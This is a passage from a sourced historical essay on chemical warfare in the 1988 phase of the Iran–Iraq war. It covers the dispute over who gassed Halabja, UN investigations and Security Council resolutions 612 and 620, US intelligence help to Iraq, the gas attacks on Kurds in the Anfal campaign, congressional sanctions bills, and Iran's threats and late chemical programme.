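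In a 1990 reconstruction, the Defense Department estimated that Iran had used more than 50 chemical bombs and artillery shells containing cyanide at Halabja, while Iraq had used mustard and nerve agents, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts*. The same page describes a 1990 report co-written by Stephen Pelletiere, formerly the CIA's senior political analyst on Iraq, as corroborating this analysis. Pelletiere went further and blamed Iran for the whole attack, arguing that cyanide had allegedly killed the Kurds and that there was no evidence Iraq had ever used it.

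The two reports do not really corroborate each other. Pelletiere reportedly relied on a Pentagon history of the war, and Hiltermann writes that Pelletiere used the same DIA data and has never added any evidence to it. American officials and analysts probably repeated one inference for two years rather than making several independent findings.

### The problem with cyanide

Observers in March 1988 had reason to think that cyanide had killed people in Halabja. Médecins sans Frontières thought so because it saw victims with blue cheeks and fingernails. Iranian officials said that Iraq had dropped cyanide and that it had caused many of the deaths, and they showed reporters a container that they said had held it. Aubin Heyndrickx, a Belgian toxicologist with a controversial reputation, reported finding cyanide as well as mustard and nerve agent in samples from victims being treated in New York.

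Each of these signs has a better explanation. Cyanide usually turns victims reddish, not blue, whereas a high dose of sarin can produce much the same appearance that the charity's doctors saw. The New York result is odd because the body breaks cyanide down and few laboratories could measure it reliably in blood or urine. Heyndrickx visited Halabja in April and found no cyanide in six samples. A test on three of them pointed to a compound of the tabun and sarin type. He attributed the missing cyanide to the delay and still concluded that there was "no doubt" cyanide had been used.

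Some victims may well have breathed cyanide, but Iraq could have been the source of that too, because tabun can give off hydrogen cyanide and Iraq's nerve agents decomposed quickly. Cyanide in the victims' blood would therefore not be evidence against Iran, even if Iraq was telling the truth in 1991 when it denied ever having made a cyanide weapon.

The attack described in the American version would also have been very difficult for Iran to carry out. Hydrogen cyanide disperses quickly and does little harm below a certain concentration. French artillery used it in the First World War but rarely achieved a lethal dose. Zanders calculates that killing thousands of people as they fled would have taken batteries of multiple rocket launchers, even in good weather. Fifty-odd bombs and shells from ordinary guns fall far short of that. Iran would also have needed a stock of cyanide munitions near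 the front and officers with permission to fire them. Iraq needed more than four years of large-scale gas warfare before it could use gas well in an offensive. Whatever Iran may have done elsewhere, there is no sign that it had similar experience by March 1988.

The story that Iranian forces outside the town mistook civilians for Iraqi soldiers also does not fit the position of the armies. Iran's allies had held Halabja since the day before, and residents saw Iranian soldiers in its streets wearing masks and protective clothing. In another version, the Iranians gassed the town on purpose to blame Iraq. The published account of that version relies on an unnamed diplomat.

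### Witnesses and Iraqi files

Survivors consistently described aircraft. Families who reached New York told their doctors that planes had dropped the gas while they were still at home, which rules out, in their case, the claim that Iranian guns fired it at people as they fled. Their testimony has limits, because someone in a cellar cannot identify an aircraft and most Kurds hated the Iraqi government. But Iraq had been bombing the town from the air all day, and there was little reason to expect Iranian planes to join in.

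Hiltermann conducted the most thorough investigation, drawing on captured Iraqi secret police files, declassified American documents, and interviews with scores of Kurdish survivors, senior Iraqi defectors and retired American intelligence officers. In *America Didn't Seem to Mind Poison Gas* (2003), he concludes that Iraq carried out the attack, that Washington was fully aware of this, and that people in the Pentagon "cooked up" the accusation against Iran. He also cites a State Department document instructing American diplomats to press the accusation on allied governments and decline to discuss the details.

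His first conclusion is secure. The accusation of deliberate invention is harder to prove, because an analyst who had read the early reports of cyanide could have made the DIA's mistake honestly. Zanders thinks the claim may have begun as conjecture and that some of the intelligence may have come from Iraq. The instruction to diplomats is more damaging than the original mistake, because officials who were confident of their evidence would normally have wanted to show some of it to their allies.

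Iraq's own records leave little doubt that Iraq gassed Halabja. In a telex of 11 April 1988, Iraqi military intelligence in the northern city of Sulaimaniya mentioned a video on sale that showed "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja". Kurdish rebels seized the telex in 1991. American forces captured far more Iraqi files in 2003, and Michael Brill searched them for material on Iranian gas. In an article for the Wilson Center, he reports finding 14 relevant files, nearly 300 pages in all, with no attempt to attribute Halabja to Iran. The nearest Iranian attack alleged in them was on 30 March, two weeks after Halabja, and involved 20 shells of mustard, not cyanide.

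The absence of an Iranian gas attack on Halabja from these files is strong evidence because Iraqi intelligence was looking for such attacks and recorded even small ones. It had good reason to record one that killed thousands of people. In public, Iraqi officials did blame Iran. Iraq's ambassador in London accused Iran almost immediately, and on 29 March a Jordanian newspaper quoted an Iraqi spokesman as saying that Iran had gassed Halabja and many other Iraqi villages. He used the accusation to claim a right to retaliate with gas against Iranian cities, an argument that Iraq's 1931 reservation to the Geneva Protocol had left open.

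The accusation against Iran outlasted the war because people with very different aims found it useful. The literary scholar Edward Said cited it when criticising American policy in the 1990–1991 Gulf crisis, as Brill notes in another Wilson Center article. Pelletiere repeated it in the *New York Times* in January 2003 to argue against invading Iraq. By then the American government was blaming Iraq alone, and in September 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell opened a museum in Halabja and told reporters to look there for evidence of weapons of mass destruction, according to The Nation's *An Inconvenient Truth*. Around 2015, opponents of the nuclear agreement with Iran used the accusation to argue that Iran could not be trusted.

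### The UN mission of April 1988

Iran wrote to the United Nations about Halabja on 17 March and soon asked for an investigation. On 25 March Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar sent Manuel Domínguez, the Spanish army doctor who had taken part in every earlier mission. This time he was the only specialist. He could examine patients, but without a chemist or a weapons expert he could not analyse bomb fragments or soil.

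Domínguez spent 28 to 31 March in Iran and examined 66 patients. In his report, which is in the UN Security Council's records, he found that 62 had mustard injuries. The other four showed nerve agent effects, including tightly contracted pupils and trouble breathing, and had recovered after treatment with atropine. Two of the four had been in Halabja on 16 March. An Iranian doctor told him that other patients from Halabja had improved after treatment for cyanide poisoning, but Domínguez found no decisive evidence that anyone had used cyanide as a weapon.

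On 5 April Iraq asked for a mission too, alleging that Iran had gassed its troops near Halabja. Domínguez went to Baghdad and examined 39 soldiers in detail and another 72 briefly. All had mustard injuries, which they dated to 30 and 31 March, and most attributed the gas to aircraft bombs. Two tests for cyanide came back negative. Even if Iran had injured all of these soldiers, that would not be evidence of who had gassed the town two weeks earlier.

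Domínguez did not visit Halabja from either side, and his conclusions do not say who used the gas. He reported that gas had injured people in both countries, that attacks had grown heavier, and that civilians seemed to make up a larger share of the victims than before. When the Secretary-General released the findings in late April, he said there was more evidence in Iran than in Iraq but would not say which country was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The UN relied on one doctor's examinations of hospital patients, and after the worst attack of the war it said less about responsibility than it had in 1986 and 1987.

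### Resolution 612

On 9 May the Council unanimously adopted resolution 612, which West Germany, Italy and Japan had proposed. The Council "vigorously" condemned the continued use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and said it expected "both sides" to refrain from using them in future. It called on all states to maintain or introduce strict export controls on chemicals that either country could use to make such weapons, according to *Iran-Iraq conflict; chemical weapons use condemned in Security Council*, an account of the vote. The text named neither Iraq nor Halabja. Zanders writes on The Trench that the meeting lasted barely five minutes and nobody spoke in debate, because some members were uneasy about the subject.

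This was an advance in one respect, because the Council now asked other governments to restrict trade. But many exporters already did so, and Iraq had built its factories long before. The Council also treated Iran and Iraq alike, although Iraq had used gas on a far larger scale.

Hiltermann blames the American accusation for both the delay and the neutral wording. A more ordinary explanation for the delay is that Domínguez finished his report on 14 April, the Secretary-General passed it on eleven days later, and the negotiations then took two weeks. The accusation is more likely to have influenced the wording, since American diplomats had been telling allies that Iran was partly to blame. But Domínguez's finding of gas injuries in both countries would also have made it easy for a cautious drafter to write "both sides".

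### What shared blame achieved

The Council never explicitly said that Iran had used gas, but it told both countries to stop, which readers could easily take to mean that both had been using it on a similar scale. Such wording allows a government to condemn gas without treating the state that used it any differently. When only one country is blamed, people will ask what its suppliers and lenders intend to do about it, but if its enemy is blamed too, punishing only one looks partisan, and punishing both is unattractive to anyone who wants one of them to survive.

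To work, the accusation only had to keep the question open for the few weeks when television pictures were putting pressure on governments. Secret sources helped because outsiders could not examine them. So did the true claim that gas had injured Iraqi soldiers. A small or doubtful case on one side could then be treated as comparable to thousands of deaths on the other.

Some American officials told reporters in April that the finding had undercut the propaganda advantage Iran sought from publicising the attacks. Zanders suggests that the United States may also have blamed Iran to save its plan for an arms embargo. It had been seeking the embargo since late 1987 because Iran refused a ceasefire, but the other permanent members were unlikely to punish Iran while it was so plainly the victim. No document Zanders cites confirms this motive.

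The Council probably wouldn't have punished Iraq even if nobody had accused Iran. Its members had named Iraq in 1986 and 1987, when few people were confused about who was using gas, and still imposed no penalty. The accusation probably did more to prevent a clear condemnation of Iraq than to prevent sanctions, but the lack of condemnation could still have mattered. In his book on Halabja, Hiltermann argues that Iraq took it as tacit approval to escalate, according to Middle East Quarterly's *A Poisonous Affair* (2008). This is plausible, although Iraq had been escalating for years before anyone in Washington suggested that Iran had used cyanide.

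After the war, several books that argued for closer American ties with Iraq cited the American account of Halabja to play down Iraq's responsibility for chemical warfare. The United States expanded its trade and political links with Iraq until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

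## Iraq's last offensives and the response after the ceasefire, 1988

Iraqi troops used nerve agent in an attack on the al-Faw peninsula on 17 April 1988, a month after the attack on Halabja and three weeks before the Security Council adopted resolution 612. In about 36 hours they retook ground that Iran had held for two years. By mid-July they had driven Iran out of most of the Iraqi territory it still occupied, using gas in several of the battles. Iran then accepted a ceasefire, which took effect on 20 August. Five days later Iraq began a new offensive against Iraqi Kurds, again using gas.

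### How the attacks worked

The 1990 CIA study divides Iraq's use of gas against Iran into three phases. Until 1986 Iraqi forces used it to disrupt Iranian offensives. From late 1986 to early 1988 they also gassed areas where Iranian troops were gathering for an offensive. In the spring and summer of 1988 they fired large quantities of nerve agent in their own offensives.

Sarin suited an advancing army better than mustard because it remains dangerous for much less than an hour in hot, windy weather. According to the United Nations inspectors, Iraqi battle plans called for firing sarin in 122-millimetre rockets at the enemy's front line, which Iraqi troops could then cross, and using mustard shells and bombs to keep the enemy from crossing a piece of ground.

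Iraq's nerve agents degraded in storage, so American analysts came to treat trucks at the filling and storage areas as a sign that Iraq was about to use gas. Iraqi gunners preferred to open fire before dawn, when still air keeps gas close to the ground. They fired sarin and ordinary shells at forward positions and headquarters, and infantry in masks and protective suits followed. Iraq had acquired this equipment mainly because its own gas could drift back onto its soldiers.

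The Iranians had learned to cope with mustard to some extent, but sarin left them far less time to react. Sarin can act within seconds, so a mask helps only soldiers who are already wearing one or who hear the warning at once.

Iraqi commanders had also become better at using gas. The CIA attributed this partly to the fact that corps commanders had been free to order its release themselves since 1986. Iraq had no special chemical troops. Ordinary units fired the weapons under special directives, which the UN inspectors thought were probably issued in the president's name.

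### Gas, numbers and armour

It is hard to say how far gas decided these battles, because Iraq's army had changed in many other ways. After the loss of al-Faw in 1986, Saddam gave his generals a freer hand. They called up college students, whom Iraq had spared until then, and expanded the Republican Guard from seven brigades to about 28. They rehearsed the assault in the desert on models of the Iranian positions. Shortly before the attack, Saddam and his defence minister paid a well-publicised visit to the northern front while the attacking force gathered in the far south. In the battles that followed, Iraq heavily outnumbered the defenders, in places perhaps by fifty to one. At Shalamcheh, east of Basra, in late May, almost all the tanks on the field were Iraqi.

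Iraq would probably have retaken al-Faw without gas at odds like those. Its commanders had allowed five days but needed only a day and a half. If their plan already included gas, gas alone can't explain the difference, and surprise or a weak garrison may explain it better. Iraq had used a great deal of gas in 1986 and still failed to retake the peninsula, though it had relied mostly on mustard then and used it badly.

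American intelligence judged that gas played an important supporting role in Iraq's offensives. In a memorandum to the director of the CIA, *Iraq -- Likely Increased Use of Chemical Warfare*, Allen (1988) found growing evidence that gas had "contributed significantly" to the victory at al-Faw. Two years later, the CIA wrote that nerve agents had caused significant Iranian casualties and greatly helped the offensives. Iraq told the UN inspectors that chemical weapons had significantly affected the outcome of the war. Gas probably made the victories of 1988 quicker and easier, but Iraq's numerical advantage and preparation already made them likely.

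### The warning of 28 April

Charles Allen was the national intelligence officer for warning. His job was to alert the government to coming dangers. He wrote his memorandum on 28 April, eleven days after the attack on al-Faw. Iraq was already moving forces to two other parts of the front, and Allen expected it to use gas heavily in both.

He also warned of a "small but growing" chance that Iran or Iraq would attack the other's cities with chemical weapons and that the victim would retaliate in kind. His first reason was that the two countries had fired more than 200 missiles at each other's cities and such strikes were becoming routine. His second was that extensive use of gas at the front and the "muted world response" to it had made it politically easier to use gas on a city.

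Allen took sole responsibility for this judgment, although he had coordinated the attached brief with two colleagues. The released pages cite no intercepted order or Iraqi plan, so he seems to have based his point about political consequences on how little other governments had done. The CIA had reasoned similarly in 1986, when it expected Iraq to keep using gas because the political consequences were minor. Allen went further and predicted that tolerance of gas at the front would make it easier to use against civilians far behind the lines.

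Iraq had at least hinted at such attacks. In late March the head of the Iraqi News Agency's Cairo office said a government spokesman had told him the military might target several large Iranian cities with chemical weapons. Iran cites the remark from a *Washington Post* report in the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2002).

Iraq probably could not have carried out the threat with missiles that spring. The UN inspectors date Iraq's chemical missile warheads to the very end of the programme, and as late as August 1990 the CIA thought it only possible that Iraq had made a few for its Scuds. But Iraqi aircraft could carry gas bombs, and people in Tehran could not know whether the next missile would carry gas.

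Other governments in the region also drew conclusions from Iraq's use of gas. In *Chemical Weapons in the Middle East*, Carus (1988) counted six countries there that could wage chemical war by December 1988, whereas only two had had more than limited capabilities a decade earlier. He blamed Iraq for starting this spread. However, Egypt and Israel had both begun their programmes by the 1960s, so Iraq's attacks could have revived them but not started them.

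### Why Iran stopped fighting

On 18 July Iran announced that it accepted Resolution 598, which the Security Council had adopted a year earlier. The CIA attributed the decision to the success of Iraq's offensives. That is the simplest explanation, because Iran had lost in three months most of what it had gained in six years.

Iran had other reasons to stop fighting. Its economy was exhausted and volunteers were harder to find. The US Navy had destroyed several Iranian vessels in April, and on 3 July an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Many Iranians took that as a sign that the United States was entering the war on Iraq's side.

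Fear of gas attacks on cities may have contributed to Iran's decision to accept a ceasefire, since missiles had already driven many people out of Tehran and Iraq had threatened to use gas. But the missile exchange had stopped in late April, almost three months before Iran gave in, while the defeats at the front continued until July. In a letter made public in 2006, Ayatollah Khomeini told Iranian officials that he would accept a ceasefire. He mentioned Iraq's extensive use of chemical weapons and Iran's lack of means to counter them, and reported that his commanders saw no prospect of an early victory. The letter is good evidence that gas influenced the decision, but gas attacks at the front would explain his mention of chemical weapons at least as well as fear for the cities would.

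### What the United States told Iraq

Iraq also received American intelligence. *America helped Saddam Hussein as he gassed Iran, CIA files show* (2013), the Gazette's reprint of a *Foreign Policy* article by Shane Harris and Matthew Aid, describes this support in detail. It draws on declassified CIA files and interviews, especially with Rick Francona, a retired air force colonel who had worked for the DIA and was a military attaché in Baghdad in 1988.

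According to Francona, the Defense Department proposed sharing intelligence with Iraq in 1986, but the CIA and the State Department blocked this because they found Saddam's government repellent. In 1987 satellites showed Iranian engineers moving bridging equipment towards a gap between two Iraqi corps south-east of Basra. The DIA warned in a report that Iran's next spring offensive might break through there, and that Iraq's army would collapse if Basra fell. President Reagan wrote on the report, "An Iranian victory is unacceptable."

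The administration then allowed the DIA to give Iraq detailed information on Iranian deployments, including satellite images. The DIA also passed on the locations of supply depots and details of Iran's air defences. Francona described much of this material as "targeting packages" that the Iraqi air force could use.

Francona said that Iraq never told the Americans it intended to use nerve gas, but added, "They didn't have to. We already knew." A former CIA official told the magazine that satellite images had shown Iraq moving chemical materials to its artillery before each offensive. Francona toured al-Faw soon after the battle and found hundreds of used atropine injectors, which show that many Iranian soldiers believed they had been exposed to a nerve agent, but not which one. He also reported that Iraq used large amounts of sarin in three more offensives and hid its use with smoke and heavy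 shelling.

The article wrongly says that Iraq never ratified the Geneva Protocol, which Iraq joined in 1931. It also dates the last sarin attack to April 1988, although it reports three more after the attack on al-Faw that month. A bigger weakness is that the dated CIA documents it quotes are from 1983 and 1984, years before the DIA began helping Iraq in this way. Its evidence linking American intelligence to the 1988 sarin attacks comes mainly from interviews.

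Nelson, in *Foreign Policy magazine says US 'helped Saddam as he gassed Iran'*, objects that the documents show only that the United States helped Iraq defend itself during the years when Iraq was using gas, not that it helped Iraq use gas. He also disputes the article's claim that Reagan wanted an Iraqi victory whatever the consequences. Reagan's note ruled out an Iranian victory, which is a different aim, and his administration had supplied Iran with anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles in exchange for hostages in Lebanon. Nelson also cites passages from the files, omitted from the article, in which CIA analysts worried about Iraq's gas. In 1984 they wrote that "apparent international tolerance" of chemical weapons made their future use more likely.

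The Week's *How the U.S. helped Saddam Hussein use chemical weapons against Iran* quotes the journalist Max Fisher, who noted that academic studies and documents released in 2003 had already shown that Washington gave Iraq intelligence while knowing about Iraq's use of gas.

Nelson is right about the documents and probably about Reagan's aim. His description of the help as defensive fits late 1987 better than April 1988, when Iraq was attacking. Iraqi gunners could use the location of a headquarters or depot to aim sarin rockets as well as ordinary shells, and by Francona's account American officials expected Iraq to use both. But neither article gives evidence that Americans chose targets for gas or encouraged its use. The best-supported conclusion is that American officials gave targeting information to an army they expected to use gas, and nothing suggests that they made the help conditional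 on Iraq ending its use of gas.

This also complicates Michael Brill's argument, in his Wilson Center article, that Washington had hardly any influence over Iraq's use of gas. Saddam might have ignored a threat to withhold the intelligence, but Washington had something to bargain with, because Iraq wanted the intelligence and could hardly have bought such satellite images elsewhere.

### How much gas, and how many casualties

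Iraq declared that from 1983 to 1988 it used 19,500 aerial bombs, 54,000 artillery shells and 27,000 short-range rockets to deliver 1,800 tons of mustard, 140 tons of tabun and 600 tons of sarin.

Iraq used most of its gas late in the war. It declared to the United Nations that it put about 320 tons of agent into munitions in 1986, nearly 1,200 tons in 1987 and more than 900 tons in 1988. The last two years account for about two-thirds of the wartime total. This is close to a CIA estimate in The Gazette article that two-thirds of Iraq's chemical attacks came in the last 18 months of the war.

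The inspectors could not fully verify these figures because Iraq had used most of the weapons in battle and said it had destroyed the records. Iraq had also misled inspectors on other points. It first described its work on VX, a very potent nerve agent, as laboratory research, and admitted only in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tons.

Iraq also had a motive to exaggerate its use of chemical weapons, because after 1991 it did not have to hand over any bomb it claimed to have dropped on Iran. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council about an Iraqi air force document that recorded 13,000 chemical bombs dropped during the war, 6,500 fewer than Iraq had declared. The document may have been incomplete, but the gap means that even the official totals are uncertain.

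Casualty figures are less reliable. Most come from Iran, and compilers have combined numbers that measure different things. The Dupuy Institute's *Iranian Chemical Casualties In The Iran-Iraq War* (2018) lists many of them by battle. The table shows some of these alongside the CIA's estimate for 1988.

| Period | Reported Iranian gas casualties | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 1981 to March 1984 | 1,200 dead and 5,000 wounded | Dupuy Institute |
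| 17 March 1984 | 400, of whom 40 from nerve agent | Dupuy Institute |
| March 1985 | 200, apparently none fatal | Dupuy Institute |
| February and March 1986 | Up to 8,500 | Dupuy Institute |
| 1988 | "Hundreds" to "thousands" of dead in each of four offensives | CIA, in The Gazette |

The 1,200 deaths in the first row supposedly came from 49 attacks, but in February 1984 Iran's foreign minister also counted 49 attacks and gave only 109 documented deaths. The larger figure may include undocumented deaths, or deaths from the heavy fighting of the following weeks. For 1985, Iran claimed that a single attack had exposed 11,000 troops to gas, but those troops were not necessarily injured.

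The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Programs* gives about 10,000 gas casualties by July 1986, but also reports that mustard alone had killed 16,000 people by February 1986. These figures can't both be right, and the second is very unlikely. About one in fourteen gas casualties died in the First World War, and at that rate 16,000 deaths would mean more than 200,000 casualties, many times the number that hospitals and UN missions knew of by then.

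Casualty estimates are vaguest for 1988, although Iraq used its deadliest agent most heavily in those months. CIA analysts had no access to Iranian officials or records, and Iranian troops left many of their dead on ground that Iraq had taken. Iraqi gas probably injured tens of thousands of Iranians during the war and killed thousands, but a more exact total would be a guess.

### The last UN missions and resolution 620

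Iraq had mostly denied using gas, but it became more open as its army advanced. On 1 July Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz told reporters in Bonn that such weapons "were used in this conflict" and defended Iraq's right to use "all means" against the Iranians. He repeated Iraq's claim that Iran had started it.

The same month, two UN specialists went to Iran. The United Nations' *Report of the mission dispatched by the Secretary-General* (1988), dated 20 July and quoted in Iran's 2002 letter to the United Nations, found that chemical weapons were still being used against Iranian forces on an extensive scale and that the attacks were growing heavier and more frequent. Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar found it "particularly disturbing" to receive such a report only weeks after the Council had unanimously adopted resolution 612. Another UN team went to Iraq to examine Iraqi allegations against Iran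 and did not confirm a gas attack.

At 2.45 a.m. on 2 August, after Iran had committed to a ceasefire, Iraqi aircraft dropped gas on the edge of Oshnaviyeh, a town in north-western Iran. In the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 3 de agosto de 1988 dirigida al Secretario General* (1988), Iran's foreign minister reported eight mustard bombs and 1,031 injured civilians, most of them women and children. Iran's 2002 letter dates the attack to 18 July, but the minister's letter is more reliable because he wrote it the day after the attack.

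UN specialists visited and found that Iraq had used the same kind of bomb that earlier teams had examined since 1984. They described an Iraqi air attack on civilians who had no protection against gas. This was close to what Allen had feared in April, although Oshnaviyeh was much smaller than the cities he had in mind. The attack also had no obvious connection with stopping an Iranian offensive, the purpose Iraq's defenders usually gave for its use of gas.

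On 26 August the Council adopted resolution 620, which ICRC's *The Use of Chemical Weapons* prints in full. The Council condemned the use of gas "in defiance of its resolution 612" and noted that use "against Iranians" had become more intense and frequent. The resolution does not name Iraq, though the words "against Iranians" made clear who was responsible. The Council also asked all states to control exports of chemicals used to make weapons, especially exports to parties to a conflict when there was substantial reason to believe they had used gas.

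In the final paragraph, the Council decided that it would "immediately" consider "appropriate and effective measures" under the UN Charter in response to any future use of chemical weapons, "wherever and by whomever committed". Its earlier texts on this war had condemned gas attacks without mentioning any consequence. The new paragraph did not specify the measures or commit the Council to taking them, and it did not apply to past attacks. Members could agree to it at little political risk, because the war was over and they no longer needed to worry about which side a penalty would help.

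### Gas after the ceasefire

Iraq's last offensive of the Anfal campaign against the Kurds, which had begun on 25 August, the day before the vote, tested the promise at once. Staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1988) travelled to Turkey in mid-September to interview refugees and concluded that the evidence of gas attacks was overwhelming. They reported that more than 65,000 Iraqi Kurds had fled into south-eastern Turkey. *Stopping the Horror*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from the same weeks, puts the number at 100,000.

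State Department officers also questioned refugees from 28 villages and photographed people with blisters and oozing sores. Congressional investigators estimated that gas might have killed tens of thousands of Kurds in these attacks. That estimate is probably far too high, since research after 1991 found that firing squads killed most of the Anfal victims. The refugees could know that the people left behind had disappeared, but often not how they had died.

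The UN asked to send experts to Iraq. On 16 September Iraq formally refused, and Defence Minister Adnan Khairallah called the Kurds "an internal issue". In resolution 620, the Security Council had promised to take the Secretary-General's investigations into account when it considered measures, but his experts needed Iraq's permission to enter the country. Iraq could therefore block the finding that would most easily have justified a penalty, and the Council imposed none.

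Iraq also hampered less formal inquiries. According to Human Rights Watch, it expelled a senior US embassy officer in September, evidently because he had spent too much time in Kurdish areas asking about gas.

Iraq's claim that this was an internal matter had some legal basis, because it was doubtful whether the Geneva Protocol covered civil wars. But Common Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions does cover them, and the State Department (1988) cited it in a letter of 7 November that called the attacks on civilians "unjustifiable and abhorrent". The article prohibits violence, with any weapon, against people who take no part in the fighting, so it applied even though the Kurds were Iraqi citizens.

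In early September Secretary of State George Shultz accused Iraq of using chemical weapons on the Kurds in recent weeks. The accusation was far clearer than anything American officials had said about Halabja in March, and nobody now suggested that Iran shared the blame. Shultz also warned that relations would suffer if such attacks and other abuses continued, but the warning did not cover attacks Iraq had already carried out.

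*Iraq and Poison Gas*, an article in The Nation, criticises Shultz for not pressing Iraq to admit the UN experts by threatening an immediate ban on sales of military equipment and advanced technology. It is hard to know whether the threat would have worked, but it would have targeted Iraq's refusal to admit the experts, on which its defence now depended.

Britain responded similarly. On 30 November the foreign secretary told Parliament that ministers had condemned Iraq repeatedly, most recently "at the highest level in Baghdad". A member named Atkinson replied that seeking better relations at such a time would suggest to Iraq that it could "get away with genocide", according to Hansard (1988), the official record of debates.

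### The Prevention of Genocide Act

The most serious attempt to penalise Iraq came from the US Senate. Claiborne Pell, chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee, introduced the Prevention of Genocide Act, which the Senate passed by voice vote on 9 September (MEES, *US Senate Votes Economic Sanctions against Iraq*, 1988). Pell's staff did not go to Turkey to investigate until two days after the vote.

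The bill would have stopped all American trade with Iraq unless the president certified that Iraq was no longer using chemical weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes for Iraq Sanctions*, Iraq would also have lost $1.1 billion in agricultural credits and $200 million in loan guarantees, which it badly needed to rebuild after the war.

On 27 September the House of Representatives passed a weaker bill by 388 votes to 18. It would have immediately banned only goods with possible military uses, worth about $200 million. Stronger trade sanctions would follow unless the president certified that Iraq was not using gas, had promised not to use it again and would admit impartial inspectors. He would have to block the credits and guarantees only if he certified that Iraq was not keeping such a promise in good faith. This would have given a president who opposed sanctions considerable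 room to avoid the most painful ones.

The Reagan administration opposed both bills. A State Department official said the administration agreed with Congress's message, but that with talks under way "these measures bind our hands". In the House debate, Bill Frenzel of Minnesota argued that economic sanctions had never made an American trading partner change its behavior. Howard Berman of California replied, in effect, that doing nothing had taught Iraq it could carry on with "business as usual".

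Frenzel had a point, since Iraq could buy much of what it needed elsewhere, and other countries had not promised to join in. But Iraq was deeply in debt and wanted credit more than it did during the fighting. The usual argument against pressure was also much weaker, because Iran had stopped fighting and Iraq no longer risked defeat. If governments had spared Iraq only because they feared an Iranian victory, they should have found it much easier to act in September 1988 than in 1986. The administration's resistance suggests that it also valued trade and influence in Baghdad for their own sake.

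On 3 October, with both bills still pending, Tariq Aziz assured Shultz that Iraq would obey international law on poison gas in its campaign against the Kurds. State Department spokesman Charles Redman welcomed "this clear statement of Iraqi policy". He would not say whether Iraq's earlier denials, which the administration considered untrue, affected the value of the promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Tells Shultz It Won’t Use Poison Gas Against Rebel Kurds*.

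The promise committed Iraq to very little. Iraq denied ever gassing the Kurds, so it could claim it was only continuing to obey the law, and it accepted no inspectors. The attacks on the Kurds stopped that autumn, and the threat of sanctions may have helped, but the army had already crushed the rebellion and emptied the countryside.

The bill's supporters in Congress thought Reagan would not risk the political damage of a veto. He never had to decide, because Congress adjourned in October before both chambers had passed the same text. The sanctions therefore never took effect, and Iraq remained eligible for the credits.

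## Iran's threats, chemical programme and restraint, 1983–1988

Iraq gassed Iranian troops for at least five years, and nobody has proved that Iran ever used gas in return. Iranian officials have since attributed Iran's restraint largely to religious principle. But during the war Iran threatened to use gas, bought chemicals to make it, produced 24 tonnes of mustard agents by its own account, and very probably loaded some into shells and bombs. Its restraint consisted of not using these weapons on a significant scale, and it seems to have had them only in the last year or two of the war.

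### Threats from 1984 to 1988

On 23 March 1984, two days after UN specialists first confirmed the use of gas in Iran, the speaker of Iran's parliament, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, said at Friday prayers that Iran could easily fill its 155-millimetre shells with toxic chemicals. He added that Iran had not adopted chemical warfare, though he could not say how long this would remain its policy. Zanders, who collected many of these statements for The Trench, considers the claim an exaggeration. Iran almost certainly had no production of its own at the time, and chemical shells are designed differently from explosive ones.

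On 3 April Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Rajaie-Khorassani, said that Iran could make chemical weapons and might use them if Iraq "repeats its crime", but only after every other means of stopping Iraq had failed. Asked whether it would be wise to acquire them, he replied that whether Iran already had the weapons or could make them in three or four weeks "would not make much difference", according to the Wilson Center. Iran would have had good reason to say this even if it had no chemical weapons.

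Iran's threats became firmer in 1985. That March, President Ali Khamenei issued an ultimatum, quoted in Eisenstadt's *What Iran's Chemical Past Tells Us About Its Nuclear Future* (2014): "if Iraq uses chemical weapons, we will give a firmer reply". Iraq used mustard and tabun in the marshes that month, but Iran gave no such reply. In April, American intelligence sources told a newspaper that Iran had moved chemical stocks to the front near Basra. Iran denied it, and a year later the State Department's spokesman said that Iran had not used chemical weapons so far.

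In August 1986 Rafsanjani announced that Iran could now "retaliate in kind to the same level as Iraq". Iraqi military intelligence officers did not believe him. They wrote in a December assessment that Iran had no effective chemical weapons of its own making and could produce only small amounts of mustard gas.

In December 1987, newspapers reported that Prime Minister Mir-Hossein Mousavi had told parliament, while presenting the budget, that Iran was producing sophisticated offensive chemical weapons. Within days he issued a correction, saying that Iran knew how to make such weapons but would do so "only when Islam allows us" and when it had no other choice. One explanation is that Iran's news agency took the production claim from a report in the London *Independent*, but that report appeared two days after the first press accounts of the speech. Zanders suspects a dispute inside the government.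 He also notes that the Security Council was then considering sanctions against Iran for refusing a ceasefire, so Mousavi may have wanted to warn its members that the war could get worse. Iran later admitted that it had begun making mustard agent in 1987, so his first statement, as reported, was closer to the truth than his correction.

After the attack on Halabja in March 1988, Kamal Kharrazi, who ran Iran's war information office, warned that Iran might have to use gas if the UN Security Council did nothing, although the country's leaders had not yet decided to do so. In April, Rafsanjani told parliament that Iran could equip all its forces with chemical weapons "where and when necessary".

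Nearly all these threats were conditional, and the conditions concerned the Security Council as much as Iraq. Zanders reads the threats as a weak attempt at deterrence, meant mainly to frighten the Council into restraining Iraq before the war became an all-out chemical war. They neither deterred Iraq nor got the Council to restrain it. Iraq used more gas whenever its need grew, and after four years of unfulfilled warnings it had little reason to take another seriously.

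### A programme that started late

American diplomatic records and Iraqi intelligence files both date the start of Iran's chemical programme to 1983, the year Iraq began using mustard on a large scale. Zanders notes that Iran was still scrambling for basic protective equipment in late 1983 and early 1984, which suggests that any weapons programme had not got very far.

Iran bought precursors and equipment in Western Europe, the United States and Japan, often through front companies run from its embassy in Bonn. When governments tightened export controls in the mid-1980s, it also turned to India and Syria, though West German suppliers remained important. Iraqi officers recorded that Dutch police, acting on American intelligence, had seized barrels weighing about seven tons in the port of Rotterdam. They also collected rumours of help from North Korea, both German states and Israel, much of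 it hearsay from military attachés.

The 1984 export controls were a response to Iraq's use of gas, but they probably delayed Iran's programme more than Iraq's. Iran was only starting to buy what it needed, whereas Iraq had already bought its factory on an open market, as Michael Brill points out in *Part III*, the last of his three Wilson Center articles on Iran's programme.

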